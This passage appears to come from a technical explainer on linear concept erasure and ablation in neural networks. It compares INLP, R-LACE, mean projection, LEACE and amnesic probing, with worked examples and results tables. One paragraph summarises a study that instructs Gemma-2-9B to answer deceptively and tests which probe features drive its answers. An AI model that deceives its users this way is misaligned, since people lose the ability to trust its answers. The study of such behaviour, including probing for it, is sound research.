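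where c is noise with a standard deviation of ¼. The second neuron knows nothing about y, but it lets a classifier cancel the noise in the first, because h₁ − h₂ = y exactly. INLP removes the direction (1, −1), which leaves h₁ + h₂ = y + 2c, and a new probe reads the label from this with 97.7 per cent accuracy. INLP therefore needs two rounds for one copy and one round for ten.

The number of INLP rounds depends on where the label is encoded and on how noise varies and correlates across directions, so the count alone doesn't establish how many independent copies there are. A high count can occur without many independent copies, and removing the single direction (1, 1) in the first example erases both copies.

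### Choosing a direction for erasure

A better procedure would choose directions by how badly the next classifier does without them. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a classifier θ and a projection P that may remove k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The classifier is trying to predict the labels yₙ from the projected vectors Pxₙ, and the projection is trying to make it fail. Their method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), alternates between three steps:

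1. Hold the projection fixed and adjust the classifier slightly to reduce its loss.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the projection slightly to increase that loss.
3. Move the adjusted matrix back to the nearest permitted one.

A projection removes a direction completely or not at all, which makes the search awkward. R-LACE therefore also allows matrices that remove part of a direction, while fixing the total amount removed. In the experiments, the final matrices were close to projections.

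The same paper contains a proof that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. For a probe that predicts a number by linear regression, INLP first removes the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the centred activation vectors and y lists the labels. The best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between the vectors and the labels. In the two-neuron example, INLP's first direction is (4, 1) and the best direction is (1, 1).

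On GloVe, removing one R-LACE direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50 per cent, whereas the classifier was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. The researchers also used short biographies of people in 28 professions, converted into vectors with the language model BERT. Always guessing the more common gender would be right for 53.52 per cent of the biographies.

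| Edit | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |

These results led Ravfogel and colleagues to abandon the earlier idea that capturing gender takes many directions. As the table shows, removing INLP's hundred directions also lowered accuracy on profession by seven points, so a researcher who saw a network fail after such an edit couldn't be sure that missing gender information was the cause.

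*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of two classes. With n classes, it uses n − 1 projections. On GloVe word embeddings, one projection reduced the accuracy of a classifier for male and female words to 50.6 per cent. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) took 14 rounds to reach 50.51 per cent.

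They blamed INLP's slow progress on the classifier it usually trains, a linear support vector machine. The machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends on the points nearest the boundary and not on where most of the others lie. Removing that direction closes the gap but leaves most of the points in the two classes apart.

After 35 rounds of INLP, distances between word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of this improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could already read hardly any gender from the vectors. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave nearly the same correlation, 0.478 on average. The extra rounds therefore mostly had the same effect as removing arbitrary directions, which is strong evidence against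 treating every INLP direction as another place where the vectors store gender.

### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why mean projection works. They defined a concept as linearly erased when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy loss that researchers usually use to train probes. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation vector.

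Equal means are sufficient because a constant guess then does at least as well as any linear predictor. The loss is convex, so a predictor's average loss on the examples of one class is at least the loss it would have if it always gave its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, that average is its prediction for the class's average vector, which is the same for every class when the means are equal.

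Equal class means are also necessary for a linear probe to do no better than the best constant guess. If the two classes have proportions p and 1 − p and mean vectors μ₊ and μ₋, adding a small weight vector w to that constant guess changes the cross-entropy loss, to first order, by −p(1 − p) w·(μ₊ − μ₋). When the means differ, a small w pointing from μ₋ towards μ₊ reduces the loss, so the probe beats the constant guess.

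This limits how many directions must be removed. Two class means lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and the means of K classes always fit in a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Removing those dimensions moves all the means to the same point, so a property with K classes never requires removing more than K − 1 dimensions. A yes-or-no property requires removing at most one, however many neurons carry it. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT with 18 parts of speech. Their method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than guessing.

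Many edits make the means equal, including mean projection. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance between the originals and the edited versions. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the vectors, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the data have the same variance in every direction.
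2. In the whitened space, find each vector's component along the directions that are correlated with the labels.
3. Undo the whitening for that component and subtract it from the original vector.

As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

where W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions correlated with the labels.

In the two-neuron example, LEACE subtracts (4h₁ + h₂)/5 from both neurons. This moves each vector along (1, 1), the line joining the class means, by an amount proportional to the vector's dot product with the classifier's direction, (4, 1). Mean projection also moves vectors along (1, 1), but it subtracts the plain average, (h₁ + h₂)/2. Both quantities estimate the label y, and subtracting either one cancels y in both neurons. The noise in the weighted estimate has variance 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the plain average, so LEACE removes less variation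 unrelated to the label.

| Procedure | Dimensions lost | Accuracy of refitted probe | Same, with variances 100 times smaller | Mean squared change (original noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | 64.5% | over 99.9% | 2.65 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 50% | 50% | 7.00 |
| Mean projection | 1 | 50% | 50% | 4.50 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 50% | 3.60 |

R-LACE would give the same result as mean projection here if its search reached the optimum. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP and R-LACE as predictive methods, because both measure an edit by how well a predictor still performs, and LEACE as a covariance-based method. The theorem about means connects the two approaches, since zero covariance with the labels is equivalent to equal class means.

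Whether mean projection erases a concept depends on how erasure is measured. Belrose and colleagues considered convex losses and proved that mean projection always achieves linear erasure. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted misclassified points, and warned that a few outliers can pull a class's mean away from most of its members, leaving the classes easy to separate after projection. Suppose that, after erasure, members of one class have the value −1 two thirds of the time and +2 otherwise, while members of the other have +1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy loss learns nothing. Yet a rule that classifies negative values as the first class and positive values as the second is right two thirds of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing the mean with a type of median that resists outliers, but finding it is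 very slow in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

### Gender in GPT-2

*A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a puzzling gap between the results of INLP and R-LACE. A linear classifier trained on GPT-2's activations between layers 23 and 24 of 48 could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with about 95 per cent accuracy. After INLP removed that classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90 per cent, and the model's output hardly changed. Removing one R-LACE direction instead lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have been more appropriate. The model's preference for the expected pronoun, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.87 before any edit, 0.82 after removing one INLP direction and 0.73 after removing one R-LACE direction.

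The author later corrected the analysis. INLP had found the direction with the cleanest separation between the groups and R-LACE the one with the largest difference, but the original version swapped the titles of the two plots and reported the reverse. This mistake had also led the author to argue that large features in a model's activations are probably not a sign of crisp concepts, whereas the corrected plots supported the opposite conclusion. In a second correction, the author credited Haghighatkhah and colleagues with a satisfying explanation of the whole phenomenon.

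That explanation fits the numbers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they were about 53 degrees apart. If the R-LACE direction was close to the difference between the class means, as the theorem suggests, then removing the INLP direction would have left √(1 − 0.6²), or 80 per cent, of the distance between the means. That would explain why a new classifier could still separate the classes.

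Someone asked whether dropout had trained GPT-2 to keep spare copies. The author found similar results in GPT-Neo 125M, which was probably trained without dropout. In that model, however, removing the R-LACE direction harmed the output on every subject, so the direction carried more than gender. Fabien, of SaferAI, reported in a follow-up on GPT-J that repeated runs of R-LACE gave different results. A developer of INLP and R-LACE acknowledged in a comment on the original post that both methods rely on correlation, so the directions they find may differ from those the network uses.

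### Eleven languages

A study of language identity seems at first to contradict the ceiling of K − 1. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. They estimated the directions that distinguish the languages, removed them from the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language.

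The directions were estimated in two ways. One used the differences between the average vectors for the 11 languages, which span at most ten dimensions. The other used the directions along which translations of the same problem differed most, and could supply more than ten. Each removal was tested with a frozen probe, trained beforehand, and a retrained probe, trained afterward.

Removing ten difference-of-means dimensions reduced the frozen probe's score from 100 per cent to between 24.3 and 35.7 per cent in three of the four models. In the fourth, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the frozen probe still scored 94.6 per cent. Retrained probes scored at least 99.71 per cent in every model and setting, even after 100 dimensions were removed.

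The frozen probe could fail even if the language information remained, because an edit can disrupt a classifier without destroying the information it uses. The failure also doesn't show that the edit was specific to language. In the same three models, removing the ten directions of greatest overall variance, which the researchers found without language labels, did similar damage to the probe's performance, while removing ten random directions did none.

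The retrained probe's success doesn't refute the theorem either. Punglia and colleagues found their directions using machine-translated competition problems from MATH, then tested the probes on professionally translated school problems from MGSM. Removing ten dimensions is enough to make the 11 averages coincide on MATH, but not necessarily on MGSM. When noise is small, as in the low-noise version of the two-neuron example, even a slight remaining difference between the averages allows near-perfect accuracy. The study shows that directions found on one set of problems do not contain all the language information in another, but it does not establish whether the models have spare copies of that information.

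After erasure, a probe can still read a property from new data drawn from the same distribution, because the estimated class means are never exactly right. If two well-separated classes in d dimensions have equal noise in every direction, and each mean is estimated from n examples, mean projection leaves a gap of about √(2d/n) standard deviations between the true means. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples per class, the gap is 1.4 standard deviations, and a probe trained on plenty of new data would be right about 76 per cent of the time. With 100,000 examples per class, the gap shrinks to 0.14 and the accuracy to about 53 per cent. Testing a claim of complete erasure therefore requires a retrained probe and data that was not used to fit the eraser.

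### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two classes can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose the values that remain after erasure average zero in both classes but have a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. No linear probe can use this difference in spread, but a rule that assigns values far from zero to the second class is right about 74 per cent of the time.

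Traces of this kind are common in practice. A small neural network still distinguished male from female words in GloVe with 85.0 per cent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, 81.6 per cent after a single mean projection, and more than 90 per cent after R-LACE. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was at chance after INLP but above 90 per cent after R-LACE, so one nonlinear probe's failure doesn't show that others would fail. These traces are a serious limitation for interpretability because the MLPs in a transformer are also nonlinear and may be able to read what a linear probe cannot.

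Nonlinear features can also be mistaken for redundant ones. In a forum exchange about experiments like the one on GPT-2, a participant gave the example of a feature f = x² + y², where x and y are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Knowing x improves the best guess at f from its mean, 2, to x² + 1. If an experimenter removes x, y is exactly as informative as x was. Comparing one-dimensional readings before and after the removal would suggest that nothing had been lost and that y was a spare copy of x, even though f depends on both.

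But x and y supply different parts of the feature. Each explains half of its variance, and both are necessary to compute it exactly. The effects of ablating x and ablating y add up, with no interaction. A strictly linear probe could not read f from either coordinate even before ablation, because f has zero covariance with both, so LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. The other participant replied that "redundancy" was still a reasonable term if it means only that a part can be left out without loss, which is a weaker sense than the one used here.

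Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can solve the problem by building an eraser that blocks every nonlinear probe, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They point out that vectors could in principle hold encrypted information, which no practical probe could read and no eraser could remove without destroying much else.

Linear erasure can also fail within subgroups. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues noticed that gender might be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses' biographies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in hospital X-rays. They used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube.

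For example, let t be +1 for patients with a tube and −1 for the rest, and let d be +1 for patients with a collapsed lung and −1 for the rest. Suppose the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, and the erased vectors still contain r = t − 1.25d. The average of r is zero both among patients with a tube and among those without, so t is still linearly erased. But among patients with a collapsed lung, r is −0.25 for those with a tube and −2.25 for those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can recover t exactly by adding 1.25d to r.

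In a language model, erased information could return from elsewhere in the network, because erasure at one layer and position removes it only from that site. If a researcher erases gender from the vector at the last word of a sentence, attention heads in later layers can copy it from the word "she" earlier on. Erasing gender at every position in one layer prevents this, but a later MLP might still convert any remaining nonlinear encoding of gender into a form that linear probes can read.

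Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fit the erasers in order, starting with the first layer, and run each layer on scrubbed vectors. Erasers that were all fitted on the intact model might not work when applied together, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

Researchers tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. An alternative eraser, which also equalises the class means but does not adjust for correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24. Both erasers remove the same linear information, so the researchers attributed the difference to unintended damage to other information. If they had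 used only the alternative, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

Even concept scrubbing applies erasers only between layers, so an MLP within a layer can decode a nonlinear trace of the concept and use it before the next eraser takes effect.

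## If removing information changes nothing, does the model ignore it?

The model does not necessarily ignore the information. Suppose a probe can read the tense of a sentence from a language model's activation vectors, and removing the direction the probe uses doesn't change the model's output. The model may well ignore tense, but other explanations fit the result. Tense may still be readable from the rest of the edited vector. Later layers may get it from an unedited token position. Or the probe may have found a by-product of tense that the model never uses, while the model relies on tense in another form.

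### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method that removes information from a model to infer whether the model uses it. They used INLP, which repeatedly removes classifier directions, to erase a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They then passed the edited vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how many predictions were still right.

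They also ran two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions, to see how much damage any edit of that size would do. In the other, they gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and trained the final stage to use it. If accuracy returns, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly before any edit. The score is so high because the words it had to predict were in its input.

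| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing commonest class) | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 19 | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
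| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe predicted with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt performance.

The large drops are harder to interpret. Erasing 41 grammatical relations linearly requires removing at most 40 dimensions, but INLP removed 738 of the vector's 768. Removing that many random directions was nearly as damaging, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden, they counted 820 removed directions, more than the vector has dimensions, because they multiplied the number of rounds by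 the number of classes. INLP and random removal then left the same accuracy, 4.7 per cent. The evidence for coarse parts of speech is much stronger, because INLP did far more damage than random removal and restoring the parts of speech brought accuracy back to 97.3 per cent.

Although removing too much makes a drop in performance less convincing, it strengthens a finding of no drop. INLP removed many more dimensions than it needed to for the phrase boundaries, and BERT's predictions survived, so the last stage of the model probably doesn't need linearly readable phrase boundaries. The researchers point out that earlier layers may already have used them.

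### Editing the copy that the model doesn't read

Researchers can also change a property instead of erasing it. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The gap takes "was" if its subject is "the dog", and "were" if its subject is "the girl and the dog". They trained a probe to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from activation vectors, adjusted the vectors step by step until the probe predicted the other structure, and ran the rest of the model on the adjusted vectors. Earlier work with this method had found that such edits affected the original BERT but not a version trained to answer questions.

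Redundancy could explain this null result. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, both equal a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a probe computes ah₁ + bh₂. The probe recovers the label exactly whenever a and b add up to 1, including when a = 0 and b = 1. With those weights, an edit based on the probe changes only the second neuron, because the first has no effect on the probe's output. If the model uses only the first neuron, the edit leaves the model's output unchanged, even though that output depends entirely on y.

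Tucker and colleagues addressed this by applying dropout to the probe's inputs during training. If each neuron stays on with probability q, the probe's average squared error in this example is

(1 − q(a + b))² + q(1 − q)(a² + b²)

For a given total a + b, the second term is smallest when a = b, so training favours a probe that relies on both copies. An edit made through this probe therefore also changes the copy that the model reads.

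However, training a probe with dropout doesn't make its direction the right one to erase. In the earlier example of two neurons with noise variances of 1 and 4, a linear probe trained with dropout to minimise squared error has weights proportional to (5 − q, 2 − q), where q is the probability of keeping each neuron. The direction is (4, 1) without dropout and approaches (5, 2) as q approaches zero, but it never reaches (1, 1), the direction whose removal erases the label. After removing (5, 2), a refitted probe would still get 61.6 per cent of labels right, compared with 64.5 per cent after removing (4, 1).

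To check that BERT holds syntax redundantly, the researchers split its 768-dimensional vectors in half. They estimated the mutual information between each half and a word's depth in the sentence's structure, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the original BERT, the first half carried 2.2 nats, the second 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had carried separate information, the whole would have carried 4.8. These are estimates of lower bounds, and an underestimate for the whole vector would exaggerate the overlap. But 2.7 is so far below 4.8 that much of the information is probably available from either half.

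The dropout probes also produced larger effects in the question-answering model, at every positive dropout rate, where ordinary probes had produced small or noisy ones. Given "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the model shifted its answer towards the group that the edited structure implied. The dropout probes were worse at reading sentence structure, so greater accuracy can't explain the difference. They may have changed the vectors more, but a large, haphazard edit probably wouldn't move the answers in the predicted direction. The researchers also improved the model's answers to difficult questions by editing in the correct structure.

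Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect, with output probabilities never changing by more than 1 percentage point at any dropout rate. These models may not use syntax, but both answered "entailment" to every ambiguous test prompt, and such a strong preference for one answer could hide a modest internal effect.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined a simpler and very common experiment, in which a researcher ablates the one direction that a probe reads. The networks in this study had to keep track of a changing state:

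- **Parity:** the network reads zeros and ones, and reports at each step whether it has seen an odd number of ones.
- **Permutation:** each input either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements has resulted.
- **Brackets:** the network reads opening and closing brackets of two types, and reports how many are currently open, up to ten.

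Jiang trained five types of four-layer network with 128-dimensional activation vectors: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained each type four times on each task, for 60 runs in all.

After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited vectors. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the ablation reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, while the new probe did as well as the old one. The information was still in the vectors, so this drop doesn't establish that the networks needed it, and unchanged task accuracy wouldn't establish that they could do without it.

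Jiang illustrates this with a vector that contains the same label twice, (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first copy. The illustration doesn't quite fit the experiment, because Jiang's probes were trained with a penalty on large weights. That penalty would make a probe divide its weight equally between identical copies, and ablating that direction would erase both. The new probes more likely succeeded because the noise differed between neurons or was correlated across them, as in the examples in the previous section.

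Jiang then erased more, running INLP until a new probe fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed, and deleted the same directions inside the running network. The table shows the share of the network's above-chance accuracy lost as a result, with the standard deviation across four runs, and the share lost when an equal number of random directions was deleted.

| Task (chance) | Network | Directions removed | Refitted probe | Accuracy lost | Lost to random directions |
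|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (0.50) | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.00 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 ± 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Permutation (0.17) | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.04 |
| | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.02 |
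| | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.00 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |

Jiang reports that ablating a single direction reduced performance on these two tasks by between 0 and 4.9 per cent, while erasing the larger subspace reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations. An appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the range of 0 to 4.9 per cent. Even these losses are far below those from erasing the subspace in the nine combinations.

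On the bracket task, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every network. Removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional vector destroyed between 31 and 64 per cent of the accuracy, so the comparison needs fewer directions. When INLP removed only 32, the transformer lost 83 per cent of its accuracy and the two Mamba networks lost 56 and 67 per cent, while removing 32 random directions reduced accuracy by less than 4 per cent in these three networks. The LSTM and GRU lost 57 and 73 per cent with INLP, but they also lost 28 and 14 per cent with random removal, so their results are less clear.

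These experiments show that ablating a single direction can miss information that a network uses. A network that reports parity correctly must use parity, so the near-zero losses were false negatives. That the erased subspaces mattered is less surprising, because for most of the parity and permutation networks, Jiang erased the answer itself from the last layer, where little remains except to read it out.

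In 12 of the 15 combinations, erasure was also incomplete in at least some runs, which reached the 100-direction limit before a probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost 97 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on parity, while a refitted probe still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy. Such a loss shows that the network's output stage couldn't use the information that was left. By Jiang's argument, it can't show that the network needed what was removed, because most of the parity information was still available.

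The number of directions removed doesn't measure redundancy either. Linear erasure requires removing at most one dimension for parity, five for the permutations and ten for the brackets, so most of the 66 to 100 that INLP removed on average reflect its choice of directions. An eraser based on class means could test parity by removing a single direction, with little risk of damaging anything else. If the network then failed, the choice of the first direction would explain the contrast between small and large losses without assuming redundant copies.

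The same problem affects Jiang's claim that wider networks hold information "far more redundantly". Jiang tested Mamba and Pythia (a transformer), both pre-trained on text and then trained on the tasks, with vectors of 768 dimensions. INLP could remove up to 256 directions, but only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On parity, Pythia lost 71 per cent of its accuracy after this partial erasure and Mamba lost 89 per cent, while removing random directions reduced accuracy by under 3 per cent. This is good evidence that the removed directions mattered, but the high number of directions could come from INLP or from the noise in a wider space.

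Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for pre-trained Pythia on parity and 40 for the small Mamba and GRU. There were only four runs, and losses can hardly exceed 100 per cent, so a spread of 40 points means that erasure severely impaired some networks and barely affected others.

In the first layer of the bracket transformer, all four attention heads distributed their attention almost identically. Jiang infers that no single head is necessary, but that the directions the heads jointly write along are necessary. The large loss from erasing 32 of those directions supports the claim about directions. The claim about heads rests on attention patterns, and ablating the heads one at a time would test it more directly.

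### Erased, but still in the output

In one Mamba run on parity, INLP removed 23 directions from the last of four layers. A new probe then scored 51.4 per cent, barely above chance, but the network lost no accuracy. The network still needed parity, because parity is its output. No later block could have brought the information back from another position, so the edited vector must still have contained parity in some form that the probe missed. The output stage might have decoded a nonlinear trace of it, or the probe might have overlooked a linear rule, as probes trained with cross-entropy loss sometimes do.

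In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found similar failures when they tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew what determined the answer. "Somebody ate apples" entails "Somebody ate fruit", but "Nobody ate fruit" entails "Nobody ate apples". The right answer depends on two features: the relation between the swapped words, and whether the context allows replacing a word with a more general or a more specific one. The researchers used INLP to erase each feature, then both, and finally the answer itself, from the vector that feeds the model's classification head.

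In one RoBERTa model, erasing either feature or both changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Erasing the answer reduced a probe's accuracy at reading it from 78.1 to 40.6 per cent, but lowered the model's own accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 79.8 per cent. The head received only the edited vector, so the answer must have survived there. In a related model, erasing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, but most of the models showed little or no loss.

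Random controls didn't reveal the problem. Removing a few random directions from such large vectors did no damage either, so a result of "no worse than random" was uninformative. Rozanova and colleagues proposed the reverse experiment, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and adds them back round by round to see how soon the model recovers. This tests whether the directions are sufficient, and its results agreed better with the known structure of the task. As with denoising, a positive result doesn't show that the retained directions are necessary.

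### Information that the model may really not use

Sometimes removing information changes nothing because the model doesn't use it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups according to how active they were and how selectively they responded to a class. Probes could identify the class both from groups that responded strongly to it and from groups that responded more to other classes. Ablating the groups that responded more to other classes had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Ablating the group that was both most selective for the class and most active typically did by far the most damage.

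The choice of ablation may explain part of this. A unit that responds less to juncos than to other things helps a probe rule out juncos. But the unit's activation may already be near zero on a picture of a junco, so setting it to zero changes very little. The unit might still help prevent the network from classifying other birds as juncos. Hayne and colleagues would not have detected such mistakes, because they measured how far the right class fell in the network's ranking on pictures of that class.

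*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features a probe reads with those that affect the answer in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They took a probe for truth at layer 20 and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

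Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared ones. Much of what the probe read therefore had little influence on the answer.

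But 6 per cent is several times the random rate, and the figure rose to 8.5 per cent on statements not used in the ranking, compared with 12.2 per cent for the shared features. As in the strawberry experiment, counting flipped answers misses effects too small to flip an answer. The other features also remained in place. If some of them carried the same information, removing 16 would have little effect even if the model used that information.

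In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained a probe on one language model's activations to predict whether its answers would be correct, then tested the probe on another model's activations. Removing the directions most useful to the probe changed only 1.5 per cent of predictions. Usama and Chang concluded that models encode correctness without using it.

The evidence for this is thin. The transferred probes were right 66 per cent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 per cent, so there may have been little information to remove. The ablation used only the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, the rate was 5.5 per cent. When models agree on a right answer, each may also favour it by a wide margin, which would make it hard to flip. Still, the conclusion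 is plausible, since a model can choose an answer without predicting whether it will be right. An observer might predict correctness from signs that a problem is hard.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly a model's output responds to movement along a direction v. They call this the direction's capacity:

capacity = σₚ(Jv)

J is the matrix of rates at which the score of each possible next token changes with each entry of the activation vector, so Jv lists how fast the scores change along v. σₚ is the standard deviation of these rates, weighted by each token's current probability. If every score rises equally, the standard deviation is zero and the probabilities stay the same. For a small step of size α along v, the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions is about α²/2 times the square of the capacity, σₚ(Jv).

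Four language models were sensitive mainly to an effective 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the text. Ordinary probe directions for 50 concepts had only 38 per cent more capacity than random directions, while the difference between class means had 90 per cent more. This fits the earlier finding that the best direction for reading a label may be the wrong one to intervene on.

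Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes, limited to at most 128 directions with high average capacity. These probes detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for ordinary probes. When they added each probe's direction to the activations to steer the model towards a concept, the median score rose by between 17 and 118 per cent, depending on the model.

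This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely partly on directions the model hardly responds to. It isn't evidence that the model ignores the concepts, because nearly everything the probes could detect was also readable from directions that do affect the output. Capacity also measures only the model's response to small movements. If a later layer needs only one of two copies, a small change to one may have no effect, so a direction the model uses could have low capacity. The study tested adding a direction, and removing one might give different results.

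### Checks that separate the explanations

Before interpreting a null result, a researcher should confirm that the edit changed the vector as intended. Probes often work on data rescaled so that every neuron has the same variance, and converting their directions back gives extra weight to neurons that barely vary. In a pre-trained Mamba model tested on parity, Jiang found that the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it had almost no effect. The probe and the edit must also act on the same vector. A Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream separately, so a researcher could mistakenly probe one and edit their sum.

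The next check is to train a new probe on the edited vectors and test it on new data. It should have a chance to find nonlinear traces as well as linear ones. Repeating the test at later layers reveals whether the model has recovered the information from elsewhere. The result can then be read alongside the model's behaviour:

| New probe after the edit | Model's output | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
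| Still succeeds | Unchanged | The model may or may not use the information, which is still available |
| Still succeeds | Gets much worse | The model relies on something in the removed directions, but the information itself may not be necessary |
| Fails at the edited layer, succeeds later | Unchanged | Another position, or a trace that the probe missed, supplied the information |
| Fails at the edited layer and later | Unchanged | The later layers probably don't need the information in a form that the probe can read |
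| Fails at the edited layer and later | Gets much worse, unlike after random removal | The later layers need the information or something removed along with it |

A drop in performance after removing a subspace must be compared with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same size. In pre-trained Mamba on parity, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one at 22 of 24 layers. But this comparison can't validate a null result, because removing a few random directions usually does nothing. Erasing as few dimensions as possible limits unrelated damage. Supplying the property again, as Elazar and colleagues did, tests whether its loss explains the remaining damage.

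The most useful control for a null result is to run the same procedure on something the model must use, such as its own answer. Erasing the answer left the output unchanged in most of the models Rozanova and colleagues tested, so the procedure can't show that those models ignore anything else.

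## Are constraints stored redundantly in language models?

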